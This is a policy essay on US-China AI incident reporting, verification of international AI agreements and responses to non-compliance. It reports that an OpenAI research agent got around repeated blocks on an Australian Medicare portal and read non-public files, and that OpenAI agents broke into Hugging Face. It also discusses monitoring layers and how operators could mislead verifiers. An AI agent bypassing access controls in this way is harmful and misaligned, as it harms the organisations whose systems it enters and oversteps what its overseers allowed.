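The United States and China have tried for some time to set up an emergency line for AI. American officials raised the danger of runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, but the Chinese delegation treated it as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November the two sides did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The idea of an emergency line came up again in May 2026, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

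In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments held an AI dialogue within their trade talks for the first time (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security (LB.ua, *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ*, 2026). A few days later, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington.

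The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), records an agreement to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" is short for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses nearly the same wording in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), with "AI" in place of "SI". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments promised to create a channel but did not publicly promise to report any particular event through it, so if one stayed silent about a serious incident, the other would have trouble showing that it had broken the agreement.

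Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Afterwards he instead announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this. In his reported remarks, Xi called more generally for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

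TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major, and whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds counts as involved. The understanding is so far only an oral promise, and the public knows about it mainly from one side's account.

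China and the United States do not appear to have settled at Shenzhen how the incident channel would work. They had scheduled another round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but neither appears to have announced a result.

Even under a well-drafted agreement, a government could pass on only what it knows, and it may not know about an incident because companies run the agents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. Triolo also thought the channel would need technical staff and would last only if the two sides could protect sensitive information.

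### The breach of an Australian health portal

An incident in Australia shows how much can go wrong even when relations are friendly. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. A website with statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, repeatedly blocked the agent, but it got around the blocks and read both public and non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

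Documents that a minister later gave to parliament make it possible to reconstruct the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to build a timeline:

- OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, about 55 days after it happened.
- OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 29 days later.
- The agency's security staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.
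- The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email.

For the first 55 days, OpenAI could not have reported the breach because it did not know about it. It later found the breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". This inability was partly OpenAI's choice, because it had given an agent internet access without the usual safeguards on its public models and could have watched that agent more closely. It has also been slow to notice other cases. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the intrusion went unnoticed for about a week, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*.

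The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Checking a report before sending it is reasonable, but a short preliminary warning would have taken minutes and let the agency close the hole. OpenAI also sent its email to an address meant for tips from the public, although it could easily have reached a senior official. On 16 September it published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, with six example reports that did not include the Australian breach. The framework puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track" (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). Delaying publication makes some sense, because announcing an unrepaired weakness helps attackers, but it does not justify delaying a private warning to the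 victim.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI's chief executive had admitted that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch". Poor procedures are a more likely explanation than deliberate concealment, since OpenAI eventually reported itself and offered to brief the agency's security staff. Still, a company with OpenAI's resources could have had better procedures if it had thought them important.

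The Australian government also had problems. Its systems did not detect the intrusion, staff checked the inbox only once a day, and the institute with the most relevant expertise was among the last to hear. Detecting a capable AI agent may take expensive skills, but requiring any message from an AI developer to go straight to the national cybersecurity centre would cost almost nothing.

The late notice may not have broken any rule. The Seoul commitments single out only a company's home government to receive detailed information. OpenAI's home government is the United States, so Australia had no definite claim to a warning. An Australian taskforce is examining whether the intrusion itself was a crime.

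### Could either power make its developers report?

If the agent had broken into a Chinese government portal instead, the US government would probably have known nothing for at least 55 days. If Chinese officials had found the intrusion first and asked about it, US officials could not honestly have told them whether it was an accident. Only better monitoring inside the company could have shortened those 55 days, though a reporting duty could have shortened the 29 days that followed.

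American law covers such a case poorly. California's Senate Bill 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but the definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so an incident in which an agent reads statistics files would probably not qualify. It might not meet Bessent's proposed standard of a national security threat either. But Triolo thought that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent was a likely trigger for the US-China channel. If so, the two governments would be promising to pass on reports that American companies don't have to make.

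China's government has stronger powers over its developers, but those powers have a similar gap. Its binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators can inspect any covered service, and the provider must explain where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how the algorithm works. In practice, the required testing largely concerns prohibited content. The rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they would not cover an internal research agent like OpenAI's.

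China addresses loss of control and AI help with biological or chemical weapons mainly through guidance. The second version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2025, discusses both risks and recommends countermeasures, but the framework itself sets no penalty for developers that ignore it. Since November 2025, separate rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. These rules seem to be written for operators whose own networks are harmed, so they probably would not cover a developer whose AI agent broke into another organization's network.

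Both states could close these gaps. Chinese regulators can issue new rules fairly quickly, and they already have inspectors and routinely demand information. The White House would probably need Congress to create a general reporting duty, so it can cite a lack of legal power for a while, but that excuse will weaken if it never asks Congress to act. An assessor could therefore learn more about both governments' intentions from their domestic rules over the next year than from the next summit.

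### Declining a commitment is not breaking one

Some governments have refused to make certain promises. On 21 September 2026, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 political leaders have endorsed. The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The call is not binding and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

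The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France are not among the signatories. The American position is the clearest. Two days after the launch, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed international regulation that would control or stifle the technology, though he added that the technology had "some bad elements" and needed watching. He also reportedly said that he and Xi both wanted regulations (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). These statements are compatible if the regulations he wanted were national rules or deals between the two powers, rather than rules set by a global body.

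The other absences are harder to interpret. France had convened that Security Council meeting, the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, and China's ambassador took the opposite position from Kratsios, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The British prime minister wants a global AI agreement in 2027. These governments may have objected to the wording, or preferred a process that they lead themselves, so their missing signatures are weak evidence of what they would accept in another form.

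A state that declines a commitment is not in breach of it. Treaties bind only the states that consent to them, and it would be odd if a voluntary statement bound more widely than a treaty. The United States is unwilling to join a global scheme, but it has not failed to comply with one. Punishing an honest refusal as heavily as a broken promise would give governments a reason to sign commitments they don't intend to keep.

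The political commitments the United States made by joining the Bletchley and Seoul declarations still stand, even if it refuses new ones. But they are mostly commitments to cooperation and dialogue, which a government can continue while opposing a UN institution.

General international law also applies, whatever a state has signed. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Lawyers have not settled how this applies to an AI agent run by a private company. The word "knowingly" would protect a government that did not know about such acts. That is uncomfortable because a government that never requires its companies to report will often not know about them.

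### States that host no frontier developer

None of the countries whose leaders endorsed the call seems to host a developer of the most capable AI models. Canada has Cohere and the United Arab Emirates has G42, but American companies lead, with Chinese companies some months behind, and Google does much of its AI work in London. The leaders who signed were therefore largely asking for control over work done in countries whose leaders had not signed.

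The United States could require a developer to open its laboratory to inspectors and has mostly chosen not to. A country without a frontier developer, such as Kenya, could pass the same law but would have no laboratory to inspect. If such a country promised to test every frontier model before release and failed, the cause would usually be inability. A grant would pay for engineers, but access would still depend on a foreign company or its home government.

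Lack of access to closed models is only a partial excuse. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a government's AI institute can practise on capable systems without a company's permission and be ready when it gets access to a closed one. It can also share methods and results through the international network of AI institutes that began meeting in November 2024. An assessor could reasonably ask whether a government had done these things and whether it had asked the companies for access.

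A state with a large market can also set conditions for selling there, as the EU does. This is harder for a small country, because a company may choose not to sell there. Smaller states could reduce that risk by adopting the same rule together.

Australia is somewhere in between. It is rich, companies want its customers, and its government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Such a law could require any developer that does business in the country to warn the authorities within days if one of its agents enters an Australian system. OpenAI could have met that duty on 12 August. But a rule on products sold in Australia would not have covered an unreleased research model running abroad. Australian officials would also still need OpenAI's consent or the US government's help to inspect how the company supervises such models.

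## What can verification reveal about ability and intent?

Most of what outsiders know about AI commitments comes from what companies and governments choose to tell them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. Verification means checking a party's conduct using evidence that the party does not control. The summit declarations on frontier AI don't provide for verification, so a government that turned inspectors away today would not break them. But researchers have worked out in some detail how states could verify a stronger agreement. Most of their methods would help establish what a party did, but only some would help explain why.

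### The steps of a check

Suppose the United States and China agreed by treaty that no company may widely deploy a frontier model before testing whether it helps people make biological weapons. An inspector can't directly check whether the world is safe from such help, so the two governments would have to choose a narrower claim that evidence can confirm or refute, for example that the model running in a certain data centre is the one that passed the tests. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists a claim of this kind, and another that training follows agreed code and data. A party could satisfy a badly chosen claim while the danger remained. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats writing good rules as a separate, unsolved problem.

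Each government would then declare the large data centres on its territory, the AI chips in them and what the operators use them for. Under the paper's proposal, this requirement would cover only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, so small users would be exempt. The verifier has to confirm that the declared work took place as described, that it followed the rule, that the declared data centres did no other large jobs, and that no large data centre is missing from the list. The result is only about as reliable as the weakest of these four checks. Simpler agreements need fewer checks. For example, a limit on how many chips a state may own requires only a search for undeclared chips.

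Inspectors also need a baseline count of chips, so they visit the declared sites, count all the chips or a random sample, and enter the results in a registry. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this to be difficult for existing chips, because millions are in use and nobody has tracked them centrally. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Chips that inspectors missed at the start would also be missing from later counts.

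Verifiers then monitor how operators use the chips. In an invented example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the verifier can match 6.9 million of them to declared work, 300,000 remain unexplained, so a prohibited training run that needs at least 2 million can't have taken place there that month. Inspectors also return from time to time to confirm that the chips are still in place and that nobody has tampered with the meters. They ask the operator to explain any discrepancy, and investigate further if the explanation is poor.

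### What the six layers observe

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* groups the main sources of evidence into six "layers". In principle, each layer could support all four checks by itself, so a verifier that uses several has a backup if one fails.

| Layer | What it observes | Access it needs | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Signed records of which models and programs the chips ran | Suitable chips, plus inspections for tampering | Early versions exist but are probably not secure against a state |
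| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Devices in the data centre that both sides have vetted | Needs research, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and similar physical signs | Sensors in the data centre and trusted computers to analyse the readings | Needs research and manufacturing |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and choose to report | Private contact between employees and the verifier | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
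| Interviews | What employees reveal when asked | Permission to question employees on agreed subjects | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | What spies, intercepted messages and computer intrusions turn up | No permission from the other side | Already in use, but hard for third parties to check |

Chip features would give the most detailed picture, because the other technical layers provide only indirect evidence of what the chips are doing. They are also the hardest to fix if they prove insecure. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Operators could add taps and sensors to chips they already own, but the readings would have wider margins of error. Sensors also need to be paired with a second method. A power meter can show roughly how much computing took place, and a trusted computer would then repeat random portions of the declared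 work to check the claimed results.

The three layers that rely on people are simpler, and they work because large AI projects are hard to hide from the people who build them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Fewer people may know what a project is doing as AI takes over more of the research, though data centres will still need builders and maintenance staff.

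### Three approaches, and what stands in the way

On 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and other researchers from the US, China and elsewhere proposed dividing verification differently, into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, they consider the three complementary. An evaluator who works inside a company would fit most naturally under oversight. The cryptography Dong describes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* is closer to proof, since it can show an outsider that an event took place without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. Taps and sensors seem to belong to infrastructure, though a signed record from a chip could also count as proof.

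Oversight is probably the most useful of the three for diagnosing the cause of a failure. A cryptographic proof can establish only the claim it was designed to prove, but an evaluator who finds that a test never took place can ask the person responsible what happened.

Scher and Thiergart name four main difficulties. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, so a limit on computing power goes out of date. Developers can spread training over many sites, so watching only the largest data centres is not enough. Outsiders cannot easily tell what chips are doing if the operator has a reason to mislead them. Highly capable AI may also create threats that earlier inspectors never faced. In November 2024, they estimated that a chip registry could be ready within a year, but that secure location checks built into chips were at least two years away. Those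 two years have now passed, and Shih and colleagues still describe the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing.

Physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras today if governments let them in. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems in verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) considers a scheme workable if states install special-purpose hardware in data centres and build a jointly verified data centre for confidential analysis. It is much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Even a written version of the reported understanding between Trump and Xi on human control of military AI would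 therefore be difficult to verify.

### Why a meter can't show a motive

Suppose sensors indicate more computing than an operator declared. The operator may have run a prohibited project, a department may have failed to report a permitted one to headquarters, or a sensor may be faulty. The reading would be the same in each case, so it shows at most that the declaration and the measurement disagree.

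Poor engineering can also make an honest operator look guilty. A verifier might estimate the chips' expected useful work by assuming that they ran at 50 percent of their theoretical maximum, a common rate in training. If the operator's software achieves only 40 percent, a fifth of the expected work appears to be missing even though nobody has hidden anything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the verifier could help such an operator become more efficient. If improving the software closes the gap, inability was probably the cause.

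Written records are better evidence of intent, especially if the party could not have changed them later. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that data centres commit to their records in advance, in effect by giving the verifier a digital fingerprint that would expose any later alteration. The verifier then examines a random sample on isolated computers. These records show what the chips did, but budgets, emails and minutes of meetings are better evidence of what managers knew and decided. A message telling staff to leave a project out of the declaration would be nearly conclusive evidence of intent, but the absence of one would be much weaker evidence against it, because people can give orders aloud.

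Interviews can fill part of that gap. Useful interviewees include the engineers who did the work, the managers who approved it, the staff who prepared the declaration, and the suppliers who delivered the equipment. An inspector could ask each person separately when they learned of the problem and who could have corrected it. Their answers may also support a claim of inability. If several testers say they spent a year asking for more computing power and their ministry had none to give, that is better evidence than the minister's own account. But employees may say what their employer wants, or blame a manager they dislike.

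### Most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate method can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose that 2 percent of checks concern a real violation, that the method detects 90 percent of these, and that it raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other checks. In 1,000 checks there are then 20 real violations, and the method catches 18. It also raises 49 false alarms among the 980 checks where nothing is wrong. The share of alarms that are real is

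18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27 percent.

A government that imposed a penalty after every alarm would punish a compliant party nearly three times out of four. Some real violations will be unintentional. If half of those violations came from inability, only about 13 percent of alarms would result from a deliberate breach.

The alarm is still useful because it raises the chance of a violation from 2 to 27 percent and helps inspectors decide where to look. If a second method with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and the two methods' errors are independent, the chance rises to about 87 percent. Two power meters that rely on the same wrong assumption about efficiency will probably both raise a false alarm, but a power meter and an employee's report are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

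An alarm should therefore open an inquiry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how a verifier could proceed, starting with a request for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts like those in arms control. If doubts remained, the verifier could check more chips, sites or employees in the suspicious area, and then ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In an emergency, it could demand that the party switch off some of its computers while the inquiry continued. The pause would be expensive, but it would be meant to limit the danger, and the verifier could request it without deciding who was at fault.

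The paper also considers partial penalties, to deter a party from committing a serious violation through a series of ambiguous ones. Repeated alarms are stronger evidence than a single alarm, but they have to be weighed against the number of checks. With the error rates above, a fully compliant party that undergoes 100 checks will set off about five alarms. A large country with many data centres will therefore accumulate more false alarms than a small one, even if both behave equally well.

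### Testing ability before anything goes wrong

After failing to comply, a party has an obvious reason to say that it was unable to. Evidence from before the failure is harder to dismiss, and an agreement could require drills to produce such evidence.

The proposed incident channel between Washington and Beijing would be easy to test. One government could send a mock report on a Saturday night, and both could record how long it took to reach someone able to act on it. A similar, inexpensive drill could have exposed the slow handling of email at the Australian agency that OpenAI contacted about its agent's intrusion. A government's AI institute could be tested on whether it can find a dangerous ability that another institute has planted in an open-weight model. A company could show that it can halt a training run within an hour of the order.

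A party that has passed a drill will find it hard to claim later that it lacked the means to do the same task. If it fails, others learn that it needs help while there is still time to give it. But a drill measures ability only under its own conditions. Staff who know the date can prepare for it, and a company that can halt a practice run in an hour may still decide not to halt a real one. A party could also fail on purpose if failure brought money or a lasting excuse, so assessors should test a failed drill as they would any other claim of inability.

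The existing AI declarations require no drills, and pilot projects are the nearest thing so far. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes one in which the British institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, to run safety evaluations on protected hardware. The paper recommends running more such pilots, then having leading experts try to break the equipment before anyone mass-produces it. These exercises would test the verification tools and show the agencies and companies involved whether their own staff can do the work.

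### What a refusal of access means

A party that refuses to admit inspectors may be hiding a violation, but it may also be protecting trade secrets or guarding against spies. Treating every refusal as a breach would settle the legal question but leave the motive uncertain.

Managed access, which lets inspectors answer a specific question while limiting what else they can learn, can reduce the uncertainty. For example, the verifier's program could examine a model inside a sealed computer and release only "pass" or "fail". With privacy-preserving computation, as Lawfare explains, a country can run an agreed program on its own secret data and give a rival a result it can trust. States could also build a secure facility in which the verifier runs the computers while the host controls everything that leaves the building. If the host fears spies, the inspectors could be citizens of third countries.

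Each safeguard a verifier offers removes one honest reason to refuse inspection. A company might turn away foreign inspectors, saying they might copy its weights. The verifier then offers a test that reveals only a pass or a fail. The company objects that the testing device might contain hidden spying equipment, so the verifier lets it choose devices at random and take them apart. If the company then accepts, secrecy was probably its real concern. If it refuses again and proposes no alternative, a hidden violation becomes more likely.

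Refusing managed access is not certain evidence that a party is unwilling to comply. Much of the technology is immature, and a careful security officer could reasonably doubt that a device is safe against a foreign intelligence service. Managed access will become a better test of motive as the equipment improves. For now, a party's willingness to negotiate terms is better evidence of its motive than its response to the first request.

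Some managed access already exists. For the risk report that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR tested internal models and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public report, but they had no editorial control over that report. This protects secrets and leaves the conclusions to the evaluator, but readers can't tell how much the withheld evidence would have changed their view. METR relies on donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest, but AI companies also give it access and free use of their models. An evaluator in this position might hesitate to offend those companies.

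Outsiders also have to judge a refusal against what the party agreed to. The Indian Express article *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* explains that no current Chinese rule gives independent evaluators a continuing place inside AI labs. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised to admit such evaluators, so either company would break its promise by shutting them out. A Chinese company that refused would break neither a law nor a promise, so outsiders could infer little about its motives.

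A verifier can still gather evidence when a country refuses access. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by the access they need, and some require little or none from the suspected country. Satellite images or intelligence reports could support or undermine an innocent explanation for the refusal.

### Insiders, and the dispute at OpenAI

Employees can often say whether a failure was an accident, but only if they can speak without losing their jobs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that all relevant staff regularly visit an office run by the verifier, so that nobody stands out by going there. The employer and the verifier would agree beforehand on what employees may disclose. Rewards could also encourage employees to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces financial law, paid whistleblowers about $600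 million in 2023, and the paper estimates that their tips contributed to fines of roughly $2 billion or more. Rewards can attract false accusations, so the paper suggests paying only when other evidence confirms the report.

A dispute at OpenAI shows what can happen when people disagree about those limits. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's platform in July 2026. The company brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

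Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak reported being told the reason for the firing only orally and without details: it was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", Korbak wrote. Korbak believes the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni was told the reason was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denies leaking intellectual property. In their joint letter, the researchers say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. All three said the dismissals could make colleagues afraid to speak.

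OpenAI says the researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the investigation found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter describes. OpenAI has not said publicly what that further breach was. It denies dismissing the researchers for raising safety concerns and says it has never dismissed anyone for that. It also repeated its commitment to bring in outside assessors.

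The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but their opinion rests largely on OpenAI's past record. The researchers may also have acted in good faith and still broken a rule, or OpenAI may have enforced a real rule more strictly because they had become inconvenient. An independent reviewer could learn much more by comparing the researchers' messages with the written policy and with how OpenAI had treated similar cases. The Seoul commitments don't protect employees who talk to evaluators, so the dismissals would not have broken those commitments on either account.

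Whoever was right, employees who have seen three colleagues dismissed may tell evaluators less, even about things they are free to discuss. An evaluator who hears no complaints at such a company therefore can't conclude that nothing is wrong. If OpenAI and METR had agreed in writing on what staff could share, both could have shown the agreement to a reviewer. That might not have prevented the dispute, but it would have made it easier to resolve.

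### When the verifier is the one that lacks ability

A verifier may miss a violation because it has too few experts or too little computing power. In the false-alarm example, a clean result from a method that detects 90 percent of violations reduces the chance of one from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent. If a weak verifier detects only 30 percent, a clean result reduces the chance to about 1.5 percent. That result would be very weak evidence of compliance, although it might look just as official.

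Neither the United States nor China, the two governments that matter most, is well prepared to verify compliance. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, contrasts the small budget of the main American testing centre with the 59 notable models that American developers released in 2025. China's government divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the best experts work in private research institutes that can't demand access to a company's models.

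A verifier whose staff can't follow an engineer's explanation of why a test failed may mistake a real technical obstacle for an excuse, or accept an excuse because it sounds technical. The first error leads it to accuse a party that needed help, and the second lets an unwilling party keep violating its commitments.

IFP, an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes build technical capacity for verification together, and that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Shared training would help smaller institutes most. It would also let American and Chinese specialists agree on what a normal reading looks like before they have to argue about a suspicious one. Governments could also test the verifier by planting several violations in practice data from an imaginary data centre. The more violations it missed, the less they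 should trust its reports of no violations.

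## Which response works when a party cannot comply, and which when it will not?

A response to a broken commitment should change whatever caused the failure. The people choosing the response seldom know the cause for certain, so they also need a way to act without knowing it.

### A remedy for each cause

The remedy for an ambiguous rule is to clarify it. *Improving Regulatory Compliance* (Braithwaite 1993) quotes a review of tax audits of Australia's 100 largest companies. The review found that the companies' disputes with the tax office were mostly about what the law meant, and that only one case had led to a prosecution for evasion. But the companies also looked for unclear passages that would let them pay less tax, so clarifying a rule helps parties that misunderstand it and also takes away an excuse from those that don't want to comply.

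A one-line ruling that safety reports are due on the day of release would have removed Google's best defence over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nobody has the authority to issue such a ruling on the Seoul commitments, though the companies and governments involved could appoint someone. Any ruling should apply only to models released after it. Adding detail can backfire, though. Braithwaite warns that a body of rules can become so complex that it obscures its own purpose.

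A party that cannot comply needs help with the specific thing it lacks. Tallberg describes how the European Union paid for exchanges of national officials from 1993 to 1999 to close gaps in knowledge among the authorities that applied its market rules. Parties to an AI agreement could similarly lend engineers, share test software, let several institutes test a model together, or allow more time. Money won't help a government that has no legal right to see a model. If nobody has the necessary technology, others can only fund research and ask the party to hold back until the technology exists.

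A party that is unwilling to comply should face consequences. Publicity is the easiest to impose, but it works only on parties that care what others think of them. Governments can also withdraw benefits, such as public contracts or a seat on the body that writes standards, and then move to fines or trade measures.

Some obvious penalties make things worse. Yang (2006), in *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good*, points out that expelling a state from an environmental treaty frees it from its duties, and that other states add to the damage if they break the treaty in return. Likewise, if one country skipped its safety tests and a rival responded by skipping its own, there would be two untested models. A better penalty takes away something the party values but leaves its safety duties in force.

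A party that will not act alone may need only an assurance that its rivals will act too. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals could not take effect until at least eleven states, together accounting for two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals, had joined. An AI agreement could similarly take effect only once its members held a set share of the world's computing power.

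Companies might also need exemptions from competition law to agree on limits. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that AI companies have asked for them. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, doubts that the companies are sincere. The government could test their sincerity by offering an exemption that covers only named safety measures, since a company that then refused to sign could no longer blame competition law.

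### Two errors and a threshold

An assessor who misjudges why a party has not complied can make two errors. Punishing a party that cannot comply uses up resources it needs and discourages others from joining or reporting their own failures. Helping a party that will not comply wastes the aid and leaves the danger in place.

| | The party is unable | The party is unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| **Sanction it** | A = 4 | 0 |
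| **Assist it** | 0 | B = 6 |

If p is the probability that the party is unwilling, a sanction has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A and assistance has an expected cost of p × B. The sanction is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which is when

p > A / (A + B).

With A = 4 and B = 6, the threshold is 40 percent. If the probability of unwillingness is 30 percent, the expected loss is 2.8 from a sanction and 1.8 from assistance, so the assessor should help. At 50 percent, the expected loss is 2 from a sanction and 3 from assistance, so the assessor should impose the sanction.

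The rule can call for sanctions against a party that is probably unable to comply. In the earlier example of 200 parties offered technical help, 27 percent of those that accepted were unwilling, well below the threshold. Once unwilling parties learned to accept, the share rose to 47 percent. The rule would then call for sanctions against every party that accepted, although 53 percent of them were unable to comply. Finding a sign of inability that is harder to fake would help more than adjusting the threshold.

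A and B also vary from case to case. If a small state is late in setting up a testing institute, waiting a few more months does little harm, so B is low and the threshold is high. If a company is about to publish the weights of a model that might help people make biological weapons, B could be very large. With A = 4 and B = 96, the threshold falls to 4 percent, and almost any suspicion would justify a sanction. In that case, it makes more sense to delay the release until someone has assessed the model.

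The table leaves out the option of starting with help and moving to penalties. Suppose this option carries a loss of 1.5 whatever the cause, because it takes time and staff. It would then be the best of the three choices when the probability of unwillingness is between 25 and 62.5 percent. An assessor who is fairly sure of the cause can act on it directly, but many real cases will fall within that range.

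### Help first, then rising penalties

A staged response begins with a plan in which the party says what it lacks, the others supply it, and both sides agree on dated steps. Reviewers then check the results, and penalties rise if the party has missed steps it could have taken. A party that was unable to comply should use the help and make progress. An unwilling party can either start complying to avoid the penalties or fall behind, which makes its unwillingness more apparent. Governments must settle the penalties in advance, since they may otherwise spend months arguing about them.

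Braithwaite and the legal scholar Ian Ayres developed a similar ladder for business regulation. A regulator starts with persuasion, moves up through warnings and fines to suspending or revoking a licence, and moves back down when the business cooperates. Evidence from Australian nursing homes gives some support for this. Toni Makkai and Braithwaite found that compliance improved after visits by inspectors who expressed disapproval but treated managers with respect. It fell after visits by inspectors who either stigmatised the managers or were merely tolerant.

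Those inspectors dealt with many similar homes, and the government could close a bad one. A frontier AI regulator deals with a handful of companies, and its own government may rely on some of them. The nursing home findings are a reason to try the approach with AI companies, but weak evidence of how well it would work.

The sanctions at the top of the ladder matter because fines have limits. Braithwaite illustrates what he calls a "deterrence trap" with a stock market fraud that earns $10 million and has a one in a hundred chance of being detected and proved. Deterring it would take a fine of more than $1 billion, which might bankrupt the firm and put innocent workers out of a job. The regulator may then have to prevent further harm directly, for instance by revoking the firm's licence.

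A party should have a chance to answer before each new penalty, because researchers cited by Braithwaite found that people's acceptance of a decision depends much more on whether they think the procedure was fair than on whether they won. The time allowed has to be short if a dangerous model is already in use.

### Paying others to comply

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund is the best-known example of paying parties that lack the means to comply. The parties created it in 1990 to cover developing countries' extra costs of giving up ozone-destroying chemicals, and they also gave those countries more time to do so. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee. The fund has received more than $4 billion and paid for new factory equipment, training and government ozone offices. Developing countries had almost entirely stopped using CFCs by their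 2010 deadline.

Under its later agreements, the fund pays a country in instalments after independent checks that the country has met its targets, and it can deduct a set amount for each unit of consumption above the limit. Each agreement combines help and pressure without anyone having to decide why a country missed its target.

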